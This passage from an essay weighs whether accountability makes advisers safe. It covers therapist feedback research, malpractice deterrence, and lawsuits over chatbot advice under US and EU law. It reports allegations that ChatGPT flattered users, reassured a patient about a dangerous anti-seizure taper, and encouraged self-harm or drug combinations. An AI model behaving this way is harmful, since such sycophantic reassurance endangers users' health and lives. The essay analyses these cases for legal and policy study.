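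The extra 5% looks like defensive medicine, which is care that doctors give or refuse mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on laws that restrict malpractice suits. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering tend to reduce the amount of care, except in obstetrics and diagnostic testing, without making patients worse off. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and a hospital association funded the research. A doctor who turns away a risky patient is also practising defensive medicine, and a chatbot that answered every question about medication with a phone number would be doing something similar.

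However, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable adverse events in hospitals became more common after states capped damages. The study compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, according to an abstract on Public Citizen's consumer law blog. The increase was in certain non-fatal events, and Courtemanche and Garuccio list the study among those that found no effect on deaths. So liability may prevent some injuries that studies of mortality don't measure.

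The standards the law sets for doctors may matter more than the severity of its penalties. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, studied changes in how states define negligence. They found signs that treatment improved when the law began to require higher clinical standards, and Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the improvement appeared in areas where quality had been low. But the working-paper version, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, estimated from changes in damages that liability plays "at most a modest role". When Bowen Wan's neurologist called lowering her dose malpractice, he was naming a rule he knew and probably had not worked out the odds of a lawsuit.

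Lawsuits also give doctors little information about whether they have harmed patients or done anything wrong. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* points out that patients seldom file claims for real injuries, while insurers pay many invalid claims.

### How often boards discipline therapists

Licensing boards discipline few psychologists. The *Historical Discipline Report* (2026) from the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB) records 158 disciplinary actions in 2025, including 12 licence revocations. In the previous four years, the annual total ranged from 138 to 185 and revocations from 4 to 23. The figures come from 66 boards. They may change as boards send in corrections, according to ASPPB's *Disciplinary Statistics*.

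Rates of discipline have to be worked out from single places. Kentucky's board disciplined about 65 psychologists over 23 years, according to *Abuse of power in the disciplinary actions*, and 785 were practising there in 2018. If that number had been constant, about one psychologist in 280 would have been disciplined each year. The rate for Canadian physicians between 2000 and 2009 was lower, at around one in a thousand, but psychiatrists made up 14% of those disciplined and only 7% of the profession, as *The Characteristics of Psychiatrists Disciplined by Professional Colleges in Canada* reports.

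A rare penalty can still deter, and discipline would be rare if deterrence worked perfectly. But boards mostly punish misconduct, and they may never hear about a therapist whose patients keep getting worse. In Kentucky, 87% of the cases involved unprofessional conduct and 24% involved record-keeping or administration.

### Whether therapists notice that a patient is getting worse

Roughly 5% to 10% of psychotherapy patients are worse off at the end of treatment than at the start. A therapist can learn from these cases only if she knows which patients got worse.

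*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan and colleagues, 2005) tested whether therapists can predict which clients will end treatment worse off. *What we have learned from a decade of research* (Lambert, 2007) describes the experiment in more detail. For three weeks, 40 therapists, half of them trainees, said after each session whether they expected the client to leave treatment worse off. They knew the purpose of the study and that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate. They predicted deterioration for three of 550 clients and were right about one. Another 39 clients got worse without their therapists predicting it.

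The therapists were nevertheless right about 509 of the 550 clients, because most clients do not deteriorate and the therapists nearly always predicted that they wouldn't. A therapist with this record could easily believe that she judges her patients well. The therapists also noticed that 16 clients were worse at a particular session than at the start, but did not take this as a sign of how treatment would end.

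A statistical formula using the clients' questionnaire scores identified 77% of those who deteriorated, but it also produced many false alarms. The comparison favours the formula somewhat, since the same questionnaire was used both to make the predictions and to define the outcome. Therapists are also not always this bad at forecasting. Simply Psychology's *Accuracy of therapists’ predictions of outcome in iBCT for depression & anxiety* summarises a study of online cognitive behavioural therapy in which therapists predicted outcomes better than chance, though they were too optimistic and less accurate than a statistical model.

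Therapists' notes suggest that they have trouble recognising deterioration that has already happened, as well as predicting it. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) examined notes from 70 sessions at a university counselling centre where clients arrived with clearly worse scores than at intake. Only 15 of the notes (21%) recorded any deterioration. For 41 clients whose scores had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, about twice what counts as a reliable change, 13 notes (32%) recorded it. Some therapists may have noticed more than they wrote down, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the omissions.

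### Whether therapists improve with experience

In 2016 Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, followed 170 therapists at another university counselling centre. The therapists had treated 6,591 patients and had on average almost five years of data, in some cases nearly 18. For each patient the researchers computed an effect size,

$$d = \frac{\text{first score} - \text{last score}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}},$$

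so that a higher $d$ means more improvement. The average was 0.94, about as good as in clinical trials. It fell by 0.012 for each year of a therapist's experience. That is a tiny decline, equivalent to one fewer success a year among 148 patients, and it may have no practical importance. What matters is that the average did not rise. About 39% of the therapists did improve, but the rest got slightly worse.

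The decline remained after the researchers accounted for how hard therapists' patients were to treat and how many they had. A 2022 replication by Germer and colleagues, listed in FORRT's catalogue of replications under *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, largely found no link between experience and outcome.

Over the years, therapists in the 2016 study did get slightly better at one thing, keeping patients past the first one or two sessions. A therapist sees at once whether a patient has come back, but she can't see as easily whether the patient is recovering. If she learns from what she sees, she will learn to keep patients, but not necessarily to help them.

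### Showing therapists the scores

Michael Lambert, a psychologist at Brigham Young University, wanted to warn therapists when treatment was failing, before the patient left. In 1992 his group began developing the OQ-45, a 45-item questionnaire about symptoms, relationships and functioning at work or school (Lambert, 2015). Patients fill it in before every session, which takes about five minutes, and software compares their score with the usual course of recovery for people who started at the same level. The therapist sees a green signal if progress is normal and a yellow or red one if the patient is falling behind. Psychologists call this routine outcome monitoring.

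By 2007 Lambert could report five controlled trials. In all but one, the researchers assigned patients at random to a group whose therapist saw the signals or to a group whose therapist did not, and the same therapists treated patients in both groups. For patients on course, the signals made little difference. The benefit appeared among those who had triggered an alarm:

| What happened after an alarm | Patients who ended treatment worse |
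|---|---|
| Therapist saw no signal | 20% |
| Therapist saw the signal | 15% |
| Therapist and patient both got feedback | 12% |
| Therapist saw the signal and used a problem-solving guide | 8% |

Across the trials, the benefit for these patients ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 standard deviations, which is large for psychotherapy, where the difference between two active treatments is usually below 0.2. These results call for some caution because Lambert helped develop the questionnaire they depend on, and four of the five trials took place at the same clinic. Giving feedback directly to patients helped greatly in one trial and not at all in another. Later meta-analyses, which pool trials from many more settings, have generally found much smaller average benefits. About four in five alarms were also false, meaning the patient would not have deteriorated, so a therapist who changed course at every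 red signal would often do so unnecessarily.

These trials don't necessarily conflict with the 2016 study, because they measured different things. Lambert's trials tested whether news about a patient helped that patient, and it did. The 2016 study measured whether therapists became more skilful with later patients. On average they did not, although Goldberg's therapists could also look at their patients' OQ-45 scores whenever they liked. Information about patients can evidently help those patients without doing much to make their therapists more skilful.

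Therapists may need more than access to the scores to learn from them. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* describes a second agency that Goldberg's group studied, where supervisors routinely reviewed clients' outcomes and staff deliberately practiced their skills. Therapists there tended to improve over time. But therapists weren't randomly assigned to the two agencies, so the supervision may not be why they improved.

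### When experience teaches

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied people who judge well under pressure, such as fire commanders. In 2009 they wrote a paper together about when to trust an expert's intuition, and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. A stock picker may have decades of practice with immediate feedback and still learn little, because the cues hardly predict the price.

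Psychotherapy partly meets the first condition. Lambert's formula could roughly predict deterioration from early scores, so there was a pattern for therapists to learn. Ordinary practice falls short of the second condition because when a patient stops coming, the therapist can't tell from the absence alone whether the patient recovered or gave up. Lambert found that patients tend to leave at about the time they improve, so therapists can easily read every departure as a success.

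A neurologist can probably learn more from his own patients' outcomes than a clinician who treats despair can, because seizures are easier to count. But even he doesn't have to learn from his own patients that tapering lamotrigine in 25 days is dangerous, because he can learn it from textbooks and other doctors' patients. Much of what makes a clinician safe to rely on comes from what other clinicians learned from their patients' outcomes, and a model can learn from the same textbooks.

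### Who asks for the reasons, and when

In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that expecting to justify a decision makes people think harder about it only under some kinds of accountability. People think more self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how people reached the decision than in how it turned out. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to drift toward it, and those who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it.

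A malpractice suit meets these conditions poorly. A doctor knows from the start that one is possible, and the law officially judges conduct rather than results. But a suit begins with a bad result, long after the decision, and the doctor's lawyer will want a defence rather than self-criticism. Good supervision meets them better, because the supervisor knows the field and asks about the reasoning while the patient is still in treatment. However, a trainee who knows her supervisor's favourite theory may just repeat it. Much of this research also used short laboratory tasks, so it can only suggest why the agency that reviewed outcomes in supervision did better.

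### What accountability does besides improving skill

Accountability may not be mainly a way of making clinicians more skilful, since it also decides who may practise. That could matter a good deal if therapists differ enough. *Predicting Therapist Effectiveness From Their Own Practice-Based Evidence*, which used data from 59 therapists and 3,540 clients, reports that differences between therapists often explain outcomes better than differences between treatments do. In Goldberg's data, though, which therapist a patient saw accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved. Boards also rarely select on results. Much of their selection relies on degrees and examinations completed before admission, which are not consequences of a clinician's advice, and a provider can also test a model before release.

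Accountability may also sustain trust. Patients tell therapists secrets that could ruin them, and it helps to know that a therapist who exploited those secrets would risk her career. Judging by the Kentucky figures, boards do guard against misconduct like this more than against poor judgment. But trust is only good for patients if it is deserved. Patients who infer from a therapist's licence that she would notice them getting worse are probably mistaken, going by Hannan's evidence.

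The reply is most convincing about people who have already come to harm, because a family can be owed an explanation even if giving it will not make the doctor any better. *Complaints against health professionals regarding patients' suicidal thoughts and behaviours* examines disciplinary cases in the Netherlands. Surviving relatives brought 37% of them, and patients brought most of the others. The tribunals upheld about 24% of the complaints, but a named professional had to respond even when the complaint failed. Some American patients sue simply to find out whether anyone was negligent. Mello and colleagues list compensation and corrective justice alongside deterrence as purposes of malpractice law, but their review tested only deterrence.

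### How much of the premises survives

The claim that consequences return to clinicians is only partly true. Few clinicians are penalized, and therapists do not reliably learn how their patients are doing unless a clinic makes a deliberate effort to collect that information. Clinicians can more reliably expect that someone is entitled to ask them for their reasons.

The other premise was that advice is safe to rely on only if its consequences return to the adviser. The evidence gives little support to this premise if "consequences" means penalties, at least among professionals who already have training, colleagues and a licence. It does support a narrower claim about information, that patients in trouble tend to do better when somebody who can still change their treatment learns how they are doing. That person does not have to suffer for a bad result, and may not become more skilful from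 learning about it.

Information about consequences is also not enough by itself. Bowen Wan described her symptoms to ChatGPT, so it had information about some of the consequences while there was still time to act. If her parents' account is right, it failed in somewhat the same way as Hannan's therapists, who saw that 16 clients were worse and still expected them to do well in the end. In Lambert's trials, by contrast, a program outside the conversation showed therapists a red warning when a client was doing badly.

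## When a company is liable for what its chatbot said

People harmed by a chatbot's advice sue the company behind it, which can be made to pay damages even if no penalty can affect a model. The company might respond that the chatbot is responsible for its own advice. Air Canada argued something close to this in a small-claims case in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could book at full price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow discounts after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

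Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for the whole website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of it against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada's written policy made the chatbot's error easy to prove. An error in medical advice may be harder to prove, since OpenAI has no page that gives the right dose of lamotrigine for a particular person.

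California has since put much the same point into a statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and bars the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, rely on it in a suit alleging that ChatGPT advised him on combining drugs. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) quotes their claim that OpenAI will be liable for harm from its product "no matter how clever, independent, willful, spiteful, uncontrolled, rebellious" it may be. That overstates the statute's effect, because it removes one defence but leaves companies free to dispute causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. (Nelson also died before it took effect, so a court may have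 to decide whether it covers his case.) Matthias's argument that nobody controls a learning machine is therefore still useful to a defendant in a weaker form, as an argument that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

To win in negligence, a plaintiff must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of care (the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable person or professional in the same position), and that this caused her harm. American judges sometimes express the standard with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

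$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a check on medication advice would prevent two deaths a year and that a court values each at $10 million. Leaving out the check is then negligent if it costs less than $20 million a year. That cost has to include the good answers that the check would block by mistake, and with hundreds of millions of users they may be the largest part of it.

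Some plaintiffs argue negligence per se, which treats the breach of a statute as proof of carelessness. In November 2025 lawyers asked a California court to group eight suits against OpenAI, and four of them plead negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). All four cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The word "deliberately" is a difficulty for them, because nobody at OpenAI took part in these conversations and it is doubtful whether a model deliberates in the sense that a criminal statute requires.

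Product liability is strict, so the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the company was careless. California courts have two tests for whether a design is defective. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Adam Raine's parents make this argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But courts reserve this test for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience, and people have only a few years' experience with chatbots. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost.

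A company can also be strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk that it knew about or could have known about. OpenAI can point to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. Failure to warn may also be the weaker claim in a case like Wan's, because she was already worried about the taper and a general warning might have told her little that she did not suspect. Her parents' more serious complaint is that she stopped worrying because of ChatGPT's replies.

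### Product or service

Strict liability applies to products, not services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out. If a court agrees that ChatGPT is a service, the families would have to prove negligence.

OpenAI has a reasonable case against strict liability. A user receives no object, and the software composes each reply for her. A patient who gets bad advice from a neurologist must prove that the neurologist was careless, and it seems odd to hold a chatbot's maker to a stricter rule than a doctor. The families answer that OpenAI designs one model in advance and supplies it to everybody, which makes it more like a carmaker than a neurologist. The usual reasons for strict liability also seem to apply, since the company can test the model and spread the cost of accidents over its customers,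 and a user can't do either.

In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But they accepted earlier rulings that a faulty aeronautical chart is a product, because a pilot uses it as a technical tool, like a compass. They added that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product. A chatbot's tapering schedule for one patient seems closer to the chart, although the conversation around it may be closer to the book.

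The leading ruling on chatbots concerns Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Conway treated the app as a product, but only for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She was deciding a motion to dismiss, at which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. National Law Review says that Conway found the chatbot to be a product, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says that the question remained open.

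Her distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to sycophancy. A model learns to flatter users in training, before any conversation starts, so the tendency seems like a design feature, but users encounter it only in what the chatbot says. Most of what GPT-4o allegedly did to Wan is hard to classify for the same reason. In January 2026 the companies settled with Garcia and several other families, so no jury or appeals court will decide in her case how to classify such claims.

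### Whether the company owed a duty

Everyone in California has a general duty to take ordinary care not to injure other people. Whether that includes a duty to protect people from harming themselves is less clear. In 1988 the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled Kenneth Nally, a young man who then died by suicide, had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, because they were not professional therapists. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is no more a therapist than a pastor is. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company has already told a federal court hearing suits over a mass shooting that it should not have to meet psychotherapists' standard for reporting threats.

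The plaintiffs can answer that the Nally ruling concerned a failure to refer someone to professional help, while their complaint is mainly about what ChatGPT wrote. Courts are more likely to find a duty when a defendant has increased a danger than when it has only failed to help. Conway accepted at the pleading stage that Character Technologies could owe a duty because it had released software that created a foreseeable risk.

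If there is a duty, the court has to choose the standard of care. A reasonable neurologist would never have agreed to the 25-day taper, so under that standard the schedule would almost certainly be a breach. A reasonable software company might test its model, add safeguards and respond to complaints, and if the court applied that standard, the Wan family would have to show what OpenAI did wrong in building the model. Courts have often held people who pose as doctors to a doctor's standard, which may be one reason the family allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine.

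### When the user made the final choice

Wan decided to take less lamotrigine, and Nelson decided to take the drugs that killed him. A company can argue that such a free choice, not its software, was the legal cause of the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide the same way, with exceptions such as when a hospital had charge of the patient.

A party who prompts someone's harmful choice can still be liable for the result. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced each other to find him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court held the station liable in 1975 because such a contest could be expected to cause reckless driving. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide while listening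 to Ozzy Osbourne. The songs were addressed to the public at large and did not urge anyone to act immediately. The chatbot cases seem closer to the radio contest in this respect, because a chatbot's reply is addressed to one person about his own situation, sometimes minutes before he acts.

OpenAI disputed causation and alleged misuse in its reply to the Raine family. In November 2025 it told the court that Adam's death resulted from his "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and prohibited use for self-harm. The company also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

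The history of suicidal thoughts is a serious point because it bears on what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI's misuse argument looks weaker. Misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and OpenAI presumably banned using ChatGPT for self-harm because it expected some users to try. The messages its systems allegedly flagged make it even harder for OpenAI to claim surprise. OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as safeguards that worked, but the family can reply that a system that detected the danger 100 times should not have continued the same conversation.

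In California, a jury can divide responsibility for an injury among several parties and reduce the damages accordingly, even under strict liability. Plaintiffs must also show the cause of each injury separately. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court. In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let both suits continue, partly because the two deaths might have had different causes, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

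Chat records make part of this easier to prove than with a human adviser, because a jury can read exactly what the chatbot wrote and when. But they can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. A user who survives can testify about that. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (summarised in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*), and he can tell a jury when he would otherwise have gone to hospital. Wan's parents have only their daughter's messages and her doctor's evidence to show what she would have done.

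### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so a person defamed in a Facebook post generally can't sue Facebook. To use this defence, a chatbot's maker would have to argue that the chatbot's replies consist of other people's information, because the model learned from their text and responds to the user's prompts. That argument seems weak, since no other person wrote "absolutely no need to worry" to Bowen Wan. The defence is highly unlikely to succeed, according to National Law Review, and Character Technologies did not use it in its motion against Garcia.

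Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. Their claim was about the filter itself and didn't depend on what anyone had posted with it. According to Mondaq, courts in recent social media cases likewise block claims about other people's content but allow some claims about the platform's own choices.

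The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, may be a better defence. Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive what its characters write, whether or not a human composed the words, just as readers have a right to receive books. This argument has some force, because a government that could punish any chatbot reply it disliked would have great power over what people read. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. Garcia's side had argued that speech needs a speaker who means something by it, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can mean anything.

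A court could avoid that disagreement. A doctor's bad advice also consists of words, and the First Amendment has never prevented malpractice suits. In the radio contest case, California's Supreme Court dismissed the free speech defence in a few lines, saying that the Constitution does not excuse a physical injury just because words caused it. The Osbourne court took free speech much more seriously. The more a chatbot's reply resembles personal advice rather than publication, the less likely the First Amendment is to protect it.

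Both sides have some trouble keeping their positions consistent. A plaintiff wants the chatbot's reply to count as the company's own words, so that Section 230 doesn't apply, but not as speech, so that the First Amendment doesn't either. The company wants the reply to count as other people's words under Section 230 and as protected expression under the First Amendment.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

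In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a suit by a young woman who said the design of their apps had harmed her as a child. The case was an important test of design claims because the plaintiff had to blame features such as endless scrolling rather than the posts and videos other people had made. In 2023 the judge had dismissed the product liability claims in that group of cases, holding that social media platforms are not products in the relevant sense, but had allowed the negligence claims to proceed. Families suing OpenAI might therefore win on negligence even if a court rules that its chatbot is not a product.

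The verdict binds no other court, and chatbot cases differ from it in two ways. OpenAI's software writes the harmful words itself, so Section 230 should protect OpenAI less than it protects Meta. But it is difficult to describe what went wrong in Wan's case without quoting the replies, and the more a case depends on their content, the more room there is for a free speech defence. Courts elsewhere may also be less receptive. Mondaq cites a December 2025 ruling in which a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had designed its service to be addictive, because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability.

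### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

The main test for OpenAI is a group of suits, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). It includes the Raines' suit, which their lawyers at Edelson PC (2026) describe as the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. When California courts coordinate cases, one judge handles the steps before trial, such as the exchange of evidence, while each family keeps its own claim. The petition for coordination alleged that the same features of ChatGPT were to blame in eight suits: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability.

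OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it, possibly because they feared delay. The San Francisco Superior Court granted the petition on 3 February 2026. Its order paused all 12 suits it covered until a coordination trial judge was in place, and barred new motions about evidence. By late July the number of suits had grown to about two dozen. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026).

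The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December, and that whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on that question or announced a trial date by then. The orders so far decide only where and how the cases will proceed.

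In one of the newest suits, Charbel Habib, an engineer in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with his 15-year-old son, Mathias, who died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents him, announced the suit in October. OpenAI has often answered such claims by saying they involve an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. But Mathias first mentioned suicide to the chatbot in late March, according to the complaint, more than a month after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If that is right, the suit concerns a later model, and OpenAI can't blame GPT-4o.

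### The Wan family and the Model Spec

Proving a design defect usually involves pointing to a safer design that the company could have used. Wan's parents base theirs on the Model Spec, a document in which OpenAI publishes how it wants its models to behave. Users can change some of its defaults, such as the tone of a reply, but they aren't supposed to be able to override its strictest rules. The family argue that OpenAI could therefore have made medication advice a firm limit too, and chose not to.

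The Raine family make a similar argument with a different example. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that OpenAI had technology to stop users from obtaining copyrighted material but did not use it to stop conversations about self-harm. In both cases, the company's own conduct is the evidence that a limit was feasible.

This is good evidence that OpenAI could have written a stricter rule, but weaker evidence that the rule would have worked, because a model can break a rule, particularly in a conversation of thousands of messages. Copied text is also easier to detect than a dangerous taper. I think most jurors would agree that a total ban on discussing medication would fail the test of risks and benefits, since it would stop people from asking whether two common drugs are safe together. The family's case looks better with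 a narrow limit, such as a rule against writing a schedule for stopping an anti-seizure drug without the prescriber's approval. That rule would take very little away from users and would have covered what allegedly happened to Wan.

### Suits by the states

State attorneys general can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation, because consumer protection law lets them sue over how a company sold its product. Florida was the first to do so, on 1 June 2026, when its Department of Legal Affairs accused OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT and breaking the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The department blames ChatGPT for mass shootings, suicides, professionals' public humiliation and users' loss of critical thinking. The last two would be far harder to trace to any particular choice by the company.

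Florida's complaint has ten counts and names Sam Altman personally. Besides deception, it alleges negligence, strict liability for design defects and failure to warn, and public nuisance, the claim that distributing ChatGPT harms the public in general. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* lists some of the allegations, including that the free version had no age check and that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety evaluation to one week to launch before Google. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that one count depends on a federal law about children's data. Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court and accused the company of seeking delay. At the end of August, the federal judge, Aileen Cannon, had not decided which court should hear it.

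The penalties could be large because they apply to each violation. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the jury found 75,000 violations, which came to $375 million at the state's maximum of $5,000 each. A judge then ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to abate a public nuisance. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

The eight states that sued in October also complain about OpenAI's advertising, according to Taylor and colleagues, and Oregon followed in November. A state that proves deceptive advertising does not have to show that a particular reply caused a particular death. But the penalties go to the state, so a family that wants compensation or an explanation still has to bring its own suit.

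### The European rules

European Union legislation has settled some of the questions that American courts are still considering. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it defines software as a product, even when a company supplies it over the internet as a service. OpenAI therefore could not escape the directive merely by arguing that ChatGPT is a service. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for death and personal injury, which expressly includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. A person whom a chatbot had driven into a diagnosable psychosis could claim without the physical injury that New York requires.

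Claimants also get help with proof:

- If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
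- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. But it can't exclude liability through its terms of use, and it remains responsible for defects that arise from its later updates.

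In Wan's case, these rules would make it much easier for her parents to obtain OpenAI's test results and to argue that GPT-4o was defective. The presumption about causation would help less, since they would still face the argument that sudden death in epilepsy can also happen to patients who take their medicine. The directive also has its own version of Conway's distinction. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. A company could argue that a chatbot's advice is information, and the European courts will have to decide whether a sentence a model composes for one user is more like the text of an e-book or the output of a faulty device.

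In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the Product Liability Directive. It would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and its AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault. Some claimants have no other route, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss, such as the fare Jake Moffatt sought to recover.

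## Whether liability changes what companies build

If the Wan family win in court, the judgment might change later models, though not GPT-4o, which OpenAI has already removed from ChatGPT. The prospect of such a judgment might also change later models, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Economists call this effect deterrence. It reaches a chatbot's replies in several steps. Injured people or their families sue, and the company estimates what such suits will cost. Its managers then pay for different training data, change which replies the reward model scores highly, test more, or delay a release. If each step works, the next model gives better advice.

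Any of these steps can fail. A family may never open the chat history and never learn that a chatbot was involved. Managers may care more about this quarter's growth than about a judgment that is years away. The Raines apparently still had no trial date more than a year after they sued. Training is also imprecise. If engineers lower the score of replies that encourage people to stop a drug, the model may learn to avoid the subject, or to add a warning and then write a schedule for stopping anyway. And if a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies.

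### What the company counts

Learned Hand's formula compares a precaution's burden, $B$, with the harm it can be expected to prevent, $P \times L$. A company that only wants to make money does a different calculation. If it expects to pay for only a share $q$ of the harms, it will take the precaution only if

$$B < q \times P \times L.$$

Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $50 million a year and prevent 20 deaths a year, each valued at $10 million. (These numbers are invented.) The safeguard is worth $200 million a year to the public. But if the company would have to pay damages for only one death in ten, the safeguard saves it just $20 million, leaving it $30 million worse off. The company would build the safeguard only if it expected to pay for more than a quarter of the deaths.

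In theory, courts could correct this by multiplying damages by $1/q$. In the example, the company would pay $100 million for each of the two deaths a year that led to payment, or $200 million in total. That equals the full harm, so the safeguard would be worth building. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made this the main economic argument for punitive damages in 1998.

American courts don't award punitive damages on this basis. In California a plaintiff must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and a company can escape most claims without having acted in any of those ways. In 2003 the US Supreme Court also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory award would rarely be constitutional. The example is just below that ratio, with $90 million on top of $10 million, but a harm that led to payment one time in 50 would be far above it.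 Nobody knows $q$ for chatbots, because it depends on unreported harms. If a jury guessed one in 100 when the truth was one in ten, the company would pay ten times the harm it did.

The formula also leaves out bad publicity, departing staff and state penalties, all of which give a company more reason to be careful than private damages alone would.

### When liability works better than regulation

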